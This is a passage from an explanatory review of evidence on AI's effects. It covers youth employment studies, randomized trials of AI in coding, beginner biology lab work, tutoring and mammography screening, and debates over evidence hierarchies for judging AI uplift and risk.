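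The French study looks at hiring instead of headcount. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a Banque de France post, reports that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) gives the figures for ages 21 to 29. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. In a separate comparison, firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

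Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| Country | Outcome for young workers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
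| United States | Number employed, ages 22–25 | Same age group in less exposed occupations | 19% below the level needed to keep pace |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Same age group in the least exposed occupations | Down 28%, against 7.5% |
| Canada | Youth hiring | Jobs with little exposure | Hiring fell there too |

These results are less contradictory than they look in the headlines, because hiring can fall a lot while employment falls only a little if fewer people leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and each year it hires 200 and loses 200. If hiring then falls by 28% and departures by 23%, as in France, the occupation will hire 144 and lose 154. The number of young workers will shrink by 10, or 1%, in a year.

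The Canadian result also fits the French one, since hiring fell in the French occupations least exposed to AI too. A decline in jobs that AI barely affects must have another cause, but AI may still have caused an additional decline in exposed jobs. The American study likewise found no widespread job losses. The three countries also had different labor markets and may have adopted AI at different speeds.

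The American gap may be a different size across the whole United States. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and it overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. The gap is larger in these records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that revised survey weights account for part of it.

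### Stronger designs without random assignment

Researchers can get closer to a causal estimate by comparing changes over time instead of levels, a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose output rises from 100 to 120 in a team that gets AI and from 90 to 100 in a team that does not. The estimated effect is (120 − 100) − (100 − 90), or 10. The teams' different starting points don't matter, but the estimate assumes that both teams would have improved by the same amount without AI. Researchers can test this assumption by checking whether the teams followed similar trends before either had AI. Similar past trends support the assumption but don't prove it, because something else could have changed when the team got AI.

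A staggered rollout, in which an employer gives people access on different dates, makes that coincidence less likely. Teams still waiting for access serve as the comparison for teams that already have it, so an unrelated event would have to follow the same schedule to produce the same pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, used such a rollout to study 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. The study gives good evidence about that workplace, but only indirect evidence about current models, because the assistant dated from before ChatGPT.

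*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million American workers in 285,000 firms. It counted a firm as an AI adopter if the firm advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. According to AI World, junior hiring slowed sharply in these firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

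They also used a triple difference, which compares the gap in employment growth between junior and senior workers in adopting firms with the same gap in other firms. Suppose junior employment falls by 8% and senior employment grows by 2% in adopting firms, while the figures in other firms are −3% and +1%. The gap is 10 points in adopting firms and 4 points in the others, so the estimate is a 6-point loss for junior workers relative to senior workers. A fall in sales that hurts both groups equally would not affect the estimate.

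This design measures adoption more directly than occupational exposure does, but it adds other problems. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it. A firm that uses AI heavily but never advertises for an integrator is counted in the comparison group, which would usually make the estimated effect too small. Some firms may stop hiring juniors before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon. If adopters take customers from their competitors, the competitors may hire fewer juniors too, so the difference between the two groups would understate the total loss of junior jobs.

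## Randomized trials of people using AI

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI. This avoids the main problem with employment data, which is that firms and workers who adopt AI may differ from those who do not. Trials therefore provide the most direct evidence for claims about AI's effects. But they are slow and often small, and each one measures the effect of the models available at the time.

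Most trials randomize who gets access to AI, not who uses it. Some people with access never use the tool, and some in the comparison group use AI secretly. Researchers usually compare people by assigned group, whether or not they used AI, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose access to an AI tutor raises test scores by 2 points on average, but only a fifth of the students given access use it. If access does nothing for the rest, the average gain among users is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 points. Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the bias that randomization removed, because the keenest students may be the ones who use the tutor.

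### What researchers randomize

Researchers who randomize tasks have the same person do some tasks with AI and others without. Differences in skill between people then largely cancel out, so a trial needs few participants. But participants know they might have to do any task they submit without AI, so they may hold some back. The design also measures AI's effect on one task at a time, so it misses any change in which tasks people choose to do.

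Randomizing people rather than tasks lets a trial measure AI's effect over weeks of work, including its effect on what people learn and what they decide to work on. But people differ a lot in ability, so the trial needs many more of them, and those who rely most on AI may refuse to join because they could be assigned to the group without it.

If students with AI share answers with classmates who don't have it, the measured effect will be too small. Randomizing whole classes reduces this problem but makes the results less precise, because students in a class resemble each other. The calculation is the same as for related questions on a benchmark. With 20 classes of 25 students and a correlation of 0.2 within classes, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (24 × 0.2), or 5.8. The 500 students then provide about as much information as 86 independent students.

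Randomizing firms would capture still more effects, such as how a firm reorganizes its work around AI. But this would require many firms willing to have their AI adoption decided at random, and some effects would still spread to their competitors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how effects are likely to spread.

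### METR's coding trials

METR randomized tasks in its first coding trial, which ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers listed real bugs and features to work on in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then usually decided whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed, at an average of two hours each. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

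The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. The 19% figure adjusts for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), so their mistake was mainly about AI's effect. Outside experts also predicted savings, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning.

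Defining the tasks in advance was important because a trial that measured output in lines of code could have reported a large gain from the same work. For each hour of work they had forecast, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
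- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of what it wrote.
- It lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

This list is more speculative than the main result, because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

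The trial has good internal validity. Screen recordings show that the developers used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed and rarely used it where it was not. They reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, but since they believed it made them faster, biased reports would be more likely to hide a slowdown than to create one. The trial's main weakness is that its estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the confidence interval gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

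External validity is limited too. An earlier trial by Sida Peng and colleagues found that AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. Both results could be right, since writing a simple program from scratch is very different from repairing a huge project that the developer knows well. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects.

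METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up. The change between the trials is somewhat better supported, because the gap between +19% and −18% is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

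The second trial also had a serious selection effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a 5% saving, although AI would save 20% of the time across all ten.

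Some developers declined to take part at all for the same reason. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running had trouble saying how long a task took. METR considers the estimates likely lower bounds on the true speed-up, and calls them very weak evidence of its size.

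Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join. Another solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

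Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people who depend on it had less reason to decline to take part. But the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Reaching the same result 1.8 times as fast also doesn't mean getting a result 1.8 times as good. If most of the easy improvements come early, the two groups could finish the eight hours with similar programs. A computer could also score the task, and METR's benchmarks show AI improving fastest on that kind of work.

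### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Developers use biology benchmarks to help judge whether a model could assist someone trying to make a biological weapon. By early 2025, models were outperforming experts on many of these benchmarks. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the summer of 2025, Righetti and the research group Active Site tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

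Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

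| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The core task that most people completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant gain on the core sequence, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The first interval includes success rates with AI from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The planners had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% to succeed with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

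The result is more informative in absolute terms. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the same counts, runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This excludes the gain of more than 20 points that the planners had expected. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make most beginners competent in eight weeks, but poor evidence on whether they somewhat raised a small chance of success. Such an increase could still matter for a rare and catastrophic kind of misuse.

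There are signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the steps of each task, and the estimated probability of some improvement on a typical task is 85.5%. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Another analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of those with AI, 79.7% completed the core task with the highest completion rate, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people after randomization can make the groups unequal. For example, if AI kept some struggling participants from quitting, the two groups of regular attenders would no longer be comparable.

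The conflict with the benchmarks may arise because experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Poor elicitation may also explain the conflict. In the AI group, 40% never gave the models an image, although people who used AI more did no better on the task where the researchers could check. The trial measured the models together with beginners' ability to use them, so it cannot support a claim that the models lack the relevant knowledge.

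A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result in the opposite direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of five people with an AI model completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the AI group about 26% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of an effect.

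Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how AI helps or misleads people. Close observation can help identify where safeguards might work, but it cannot show how large AI's effect is. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since AI can add little to a task that most people already manage. But if a task is too hard, almost nobody completes it with AI either, as happened in the Active Site trial.

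### Tutoring

Three AI tutor trials that appeared in 2026 gave different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

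In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested the teaching site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile.

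An average of the three results would be close to zero, unlike any of the individual results. GRADE raters would look for an explanation of the differences, but the trials differed in country, age group, tutor, outcome and how far teachers guided the students. Three trials are too few to tell which of these mattered.

Few students in the Tennessee trial used the tutor, so the result is weak evidence of how it affects students who do. It is better evidence of what a school can expect if it just makes the tutor available. The university result suggests that access can do harm, but a final grade measures learning less directly than a test taken without AI. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product in the Sierra Leone trial, so an independent repeat would be especially valuable.

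The common finding that AI helps the weakest people most also does not hold in every trial. Less experienced agents gained the most in the call center that introduced an AI assistant in stages, but in Sierra Leone the stronger students gained the most.

### Breast cancer screening

The largest of these trials randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the AI group, software rated each woman's risk, and usually only the highest-risk X-rays went to a second radiologist. An interim analysis found that this reduced readings by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the full results (2026).

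| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI detected 76 more cancers, with no more false alarms. But early detection only helps if it changes what happens later. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are closer to the outcome women care about because they often grow fast and the screening either missed them or came too early to find them. They were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% less common to 18% more common. The reduction could be due to chance, but a large increase is unlikely.

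Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected at screening, can overstate the benefit of AI. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Finding more cancers therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity.

Random assignment made the two groups of women similar, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Most of the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI therefore must not have been going to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The trial provides strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, moderate evidence that interval cancers do not become much more common, and no direct evidence yet about deaths.

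### Threats to validity

Many of the weaknesses in trials of AI are familiar from medicine. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The researchers described nine kinds of problem. Paskov and colleagues consider only one, that the treatment can change during the trial, to be specific to language models.

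Unlike a drug's formula, the AI models used in a trial can change while it is running. Participants in the Active Site trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version instead. That makes it clear what the trial tested, but the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

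Four other problems have precedents in medicine, but Paskov and colleagues think the standard remedies are not good enough for AI:

- Researchers have to decide what "without AI" means. Search engines now include AI answers, so a group with no AI at all may no longer resemble how anyone works. A firm deciding whether to buy a new model needs a comparison with the tools its staff already use.
- People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. Active Site blocked it on the participants' devices and on the network, and 4 of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasional use. A school or an office would find this much harder to prevent.
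- Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they work and how they rate the results. Blinding the judges, as Active Site did, solves only part of this problem.
- People differ in how well they use AI, and they are getting better at it. The same model might help people more a year later.

There are also signs of publication bias. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them because of commercial or security concerns.

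For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold for strong evidence, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. METR's early-2025 slowdown result would not meet it. The stricter threshold would prevent some false alarms, which is useful because a single surprising trial gets a lot of attention in this field. But a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a given effect at the 0.05 threshold would need about 60% more participants to keep that chance at 0.005. When the question is whether AI helps people do something dangerous, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm, so the same threshold doesn't suit every decision.

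A more widely useful recommendation is to state each result in a fixed form that names the people, the task, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. METR's first result would read, "Among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased the time per task by 19% (2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI." Stated this way, the result is hard to mistake for a finding that AI slows programmers down in general. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

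### How results expire

A trial of people using AI takes much longer than the interval between new models. According to Righetti, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Its results appeared six months after the last session. The trial is still sound evidence about mid-2025 models, just as the trials of covid-19 antibodies remained sound evidence about the earlier variants. But it is indirect evidence for a decision about current models, so a GRADE rater would lower its rating.

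How well a trial of an older model applies to newer ones depends partly on its result. If beginners did better with the older model, they will probably also do better with a more capable one, but a newer model might help even where an older one did not. Harms are harder to project, because a tutor that gives better answers could teach students more or make it easier for them to avoid thinking.

Some findings from these trials remain useful after the estimate of AI's effect is out of date. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of beginners completed the core tasks without AI. That figure had been in dispute, and it does not depend on any AI model, so researchers can use it to choose sample sizes for later trials. METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed is also partly about people, so it remains a reason to distrust self-reports, although the size of the error may have changed.

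Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks (an estimated $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another). Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a second model is fairly cheap. METR's post identifies a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle. It also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants and test each new model as it appears.

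This schedule assumes that a company can respond if a trial shows that its model is more dangerous than expected. The company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a company plans to release a model's weights, the trial would need to come before the release.

A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests the cheaper approach of paying engineers to do the same set of tasks with each new model. Fifty tasks that take about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Researchers would compare these times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI, so the total speed-up would be only as reliable as those estimates. As with METR's time horizons, comparisons between models would be more reliable than the totals. Researchers would still need to assign the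 engineers to models at random and make sure that nobody did the same task twice.

### Correlates of uplift

Even frequent trials could not cover every model, so developers will continue to rely on benchmarks between trials. Righetti argues that trials should be used to check whether benchmarks predict real effects. Similarly, once vaccine trials have shown what antibody level goes with protection from a disease, regulators can approve an updated vaccine based on its antibody results without waiting to count infections. Researchers call this antibody level a correlate of protection, and a benchmark that predicts how much AI helps people would be a correlate of uplift.

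To find how benchmark scores relate to how much models help people, researchers could randomly assign people to work without AI or with one of several models that have different scores. Suppose models that score 40, 60 and 80 raise people's success rates by 2, 5 and 8 percentage points. Each extra benchmark point then corresponds to a further increase of 0.15 percentage points. A new model that scores 70 should raise the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points, and its developer could estimate this in a day.

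A prediction for a model that scores 95 would be less reliable, because no trial has tested a model that good. Many biology benchmarks are also close to saturated, so they can't predict differences between new models. The existing trials do not yet provide a curve relating benchmark scores to trial results. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so it gives one overall result, not one for each model. METR's pilot assigned people to specific models, but it compared only two on a single task.

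A correlate can also stop predicting the outcome, as the count of extra heartbeats did once doctors used drugs to suppress them. Higher-scoring models might help people more until a developer trains a model specifically on the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the trials from time to time, especially after developers change how they train models or people change how they use them.

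## Whether kinds of study can be ranked for AI

Several researchers have proposed evidence hierarchies for AI, similar to the one the Canadian task force drew up for medicine in 1979. Some rank kinds of study, while others rank outcomes or the wording of claims. Philosophers and economists have objected to medicine's hierarchies, and most of their objections apply to AI too.

### Rankings proposed for AI

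*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biological security organization SecureBio, ranks evidence that AI increases the risk of biological attacks. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, including expert interviews, forecasts and accounts of why past attempts to make bioweapons failed. These arguments attracted the field's first researchers and funding but seldom persuade skeptics. The second tier is tests of models, the third is uplift studies in real laboratories, and the highest is actual attacks and near misses.

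SecureBio compares model tests to laboratory experiments in drug development, which come between reasoning about mechanisms and trials in patients. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large uplift study. (Righetti's estimate for one leading biology benchmark was much higher.)

SecureBio gives demonstrations no tier because it sees them mainly as a way to present evidence from tests and trials. This makes sense for a claim about risk, since one alarming conversation with a model is little evidence of how much AI helps attackers in general, but it would not suit a claim that a model can do something at all.

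Real attacks, the top tier, are weaker evidence than they look. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, so investigators would struggle to prove that AI made the difference. Like a case report, an attack would therefore be weak proof of cause. The ranking also applies only to evidence of danger, since the absence of attacks using a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe. SecureBio considers model tests useful for ruling out a danger if testers have elicited the model's abilities properly, but warns that wrongly ruling one out is far worse than a false alarm.

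*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) ranks methods of checking AI systems, especially for bias, on two scales. The internal scale concerns whether testers can trace a system's behavior to its design, and rises from simple accuracy scores to combined tests of causes, robustness and uncertainty. The external scale concerns whether the behavior carries over to other settings. Simulations rank lowest, followed by benchmarks, realistic tasks, tests that examine a system's inner workings and, at the top, long-term monitoring in real use.

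With two scales, a method can rank high on one and low on the other. A comparison with a control group gets the top internal level but, because it is an experiment, only the lowest two external levels. That is too harsh as a general rule, since the Swedish mammography trial was an experiment carried out in ordinary screening. It is also unclear why examining a model's inner workings should be better evidence about new settings than testing the model on realistic work.

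In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) ranks claims instead of studies. The ranking has seven levels, each with its own wording and required evidence. At the lowest level, researchers may say only that an AI "proposed" a mechanism. The next five levels require, in order, support from a model or simulation, a controlled experiment, independent replication, evidence of causation, and replication in several contexts. The top level, for claims that a finding is ready for practical use, also requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

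One of Li's examples is A-Lab, a laboratory where robots make and analyze inorganic materials. Many people repeated the claim that it had discovered 43 new materials. After a correction to the original paper, Li accepts the narrower claim that the laboratory automatically proposed, made and analyzed a set of target compounds. The experiments did not settle whether any of the compounds were new, because that depends on identifying them correctly and checking them against existing databases.

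### A ranking of outcomes from radiology

The most widely used of these schemes dates from 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury proposed six levels for judging medical imaging. Researchers have since adapted the levels for AI software that reads scans. They rank studies by what they measure rather than by their design.

*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) applied the adapted levels to 60 studies of 16 products approved for sale in Europe. Some studies counted at more than one level.

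| Level | What the study measures | Studies of lung-screening AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the software works consistently and could be useful | 13 |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How accurate the software is on its own | 42 |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether it changes or improves radiologists' diagnoses | 15 |
| 4. Treatment | Whether it changes decisions about patients' care | 1 |
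| 5. Patient outcomes | Whether patients live longer or better | 0 |
| 6. Society | Whether the benefits justify the costs | 0 |

Six of the 16 products had no published studies. The broader market looks somewhat better. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that 66% of 173 products had at least one peer-reviewed study in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Although there was much more evidence, the share of papers that went beyond technical performance and accuracy hardly changed, at 22% in the earlier review and 24% among the papers added since. Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the companies selling the products.

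The same gap exists for general-purpose AI. A benchmark score is comparable to level 2 because it describes the model working alone. Trials of people using AI are comparable to levels 3 to 5, depending on whether they measure people's judgments, their decisions or the final outcome.

*Beyond Accuracy*, an article on tests for infectious diseases, reports that Fryback and Thornbury considered every level necessary but none sufficient on its own. An accurate program does not help patients if radiologists ignore it. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level for how well a system works in a particular hospital, since results from elsewhere may not apply there.

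The levels help researchers see which questions nobody has studied, but they don't measure the quality of the answers. A careless study of survival gets a higher level (5) than an excellent study of accuracy (2). A reader needs to know both how close the outcome is to what matters and how well the researchers measured it.

| Scheme | What it ranks | From lowest to highest | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
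| SecureBio | Evidence that AI increases biological risk | Theory, model tests, uplift studies, incidents | Demonstrations; differences in quality within a tier |
| Maghool and Ceravolo | Methods of checking AI systems | Internal: simple scores to combined tests. External: simulations to long-term monitoring | How large and precise a result is |
| Li | Scientific claims | "Proposed" to ready for practical use | How much evidence each field should require |
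| Fryback and Thornbury | Outcomes that studies measure | Technical performance to costs and benefits for society | How well researchers did the study |

None of these schemes rates a whole body of evidence on one outcome, as GRADE does.

### What "higher" means

A ranking that puts trials above model tests could mean several things, and Jerkert (2021) distinguishes four in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*. The strictest is that every trial provides stronger evidence than every study of a lower-ranked kind. Jerkert rejects this because a trial can be so badly run that a good observational study is more trustworthy. Another is that a trial provides stronger evidence when everything else is equal. But trials and other studies usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what "everything else" would be.

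Jerkert finds the other two more plausible. Trials may be typically stronger, meaning that an ordinary trial gives stronger evidence than an ordinary study of the other kind, or ideally stronger, meaning that the best achievable trial gives stronger evidence than the best achievable alternative. These two senses can produce opposite rankings. Suppose raters could score the strength of evidence out of 100, and five uplift trials score 15, 25, 35, 60 and 95, while five model tests score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Model tests are typically stronger, because their median score is 50 and the trials' is 35. But trials are ideally stronger, because the best trial scores 95 and the best model test scores 60.

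SecureBio's ranking makes most sense as a claim about ideal studies. SecureBio itself describes small, cheap laboratory studies as hardly better than anecdotes, and considers only the Active Site trial large enough to be a proper uplift study. A reader who applied the ranking to typical studies would trust the ten-participant Los Alamos pilot more than a carefully built benchmark.

Jerkert argues that GRADE fits the "typically stronger" meaning better. If GRADE's starting ratings described ideal studies, raters would only need to lower them, but they can also raise the rating of observational studies. There are still so few trials of AI that it is hard to establish whether they are typically stronger. Even in medicine, some researchers argue that trials and observational studies of the same treatments give practically the same results. Jerkert points out that this would not refute the claim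 that trials are ideally stronger, since the comparisons include many mediocre studies.

The distinction affects what a ranking is good for. If trials are stronger under ideal conditions, a funder has a reason to pay for a good one. But a reader can't use that ranking to decide whether to believe a flawed trial or an observational study with different flaws. Jerkert concludes that rankings help little when combining evidence from several studies.

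The right order can also depend on who is asking and how much time they have. Some medical hierarchies give the top rank to trials in which one patient alternates between treatments, because they provide the best evidence about that patient. Similarly, a company deciding whether to buy an AI tool may learn more from a small, well-run trial with its own staff than from a large trial at another firm. Jerkert suggests that the textbook advice to skip non-randomized studies may have been reasonable for a doctor with a few minutes to decide, though it is a poor rule for a committee with months.

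### Why a sound trial may not travel

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright reject any special status for randomized trials. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, they argue that the best method depends on the question, what researchers already know and the consequences of different mistakes. They do not propose a ranking of their own.

Part of their argument concerns the trial itself. In simplified form, the difference a trial observes between its two groups is:

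observed difference = average effect of the treatment + difference due to everything else

Randomization makes the last term zero on average over repeated assignments, but the term can still be nonzero in any one trial. Suppose two of the ten people in the Los Alamos pilot had a rare talent for laboratory work. Random assignment to two groups of five would put both in the same group 44% of the time. A proper confidence interval allows for chance imbalances like this, which is one reason small trials have wide intervals.

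Trials can also have biases that other data avoid, such as when participants behave differently because they know whether they have AI. Deaton and Cartwright note that studies using administrative records sometimes avoid this problem. The workers in the American payroll data, for example, were not trying to please or impress researchers.

Deaton and Cartwright's more important argument is that a trial provides evidence about the people who took part, and that extending the result to others requires further evidence. Their example is an American experiment on health insurance, which found that medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2% for each 1% increase in the share of the bill that patients paid. Policy analysts kept using this figure as if it were a universal constant, although more recent studies reportedly failed to reproduce it.

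An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a tool cuts task time by 30% for workers who can spot its mistakes and increases it by 10% for those who can't. In a trial where 80% of participants can spot mistakes, the average saving is (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 10), or 22%. At a firm where only 20% can, it is (0.2 × 30) − (0.8 × 10), or −2%. If the firm relied on the trial, it would expect a saving and get a slight slowdown, even if the trial had no flaws.

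The firm could have predicted its own result if it had known why the tool helped and how many of its workers could spot mistakes. This is the main case for evidence about mechanisms, or how a treatment produces its effect. Blunt names several philosophers who argue that evidence-based medicine undervalues such evidence. Deaton and Cartwright also want trials to help find out why things work, as well as what works.

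Evidence about mechanisms could also help researchers apply the results of old AI trials to new models. SecureBio suggests examining where participants in an uplift study went wrong. If the model's answers lacked a warning about a common laboratory mistake, researchers can test whether a newer model's answers include it. That improvement would be a specific reason to expect more uplift, but it wouldn't be proof, because participants might still ignore the warning or fail at the next step.

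Mechanisms are often harder to establish than effects. The evidence from METR's first coding trial is much stronger on whether AI slowed developers down than on why. Doctors also had a convincing mechanism for the arrhythmia drugs, yet the drugs killed patients. Evidence about mechanisms is therefore more useful for judging where a measured effect will apply than for replacing the measurement.

### The defenders' replies

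Defenders of trials reply that a result has to be right before anyone can apply it elsewhere. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, cites the argument that internal validity is a prerequisite for external validity. It adds that the priority for a new treatment may be to show that it works at all under tightly controlled conditions. Deaton and Cartwright accept the argument about validity as a warning that bad trials are unlikely to generalize, but they object to assuming that good trials generalize unless somebody proves otherwise.

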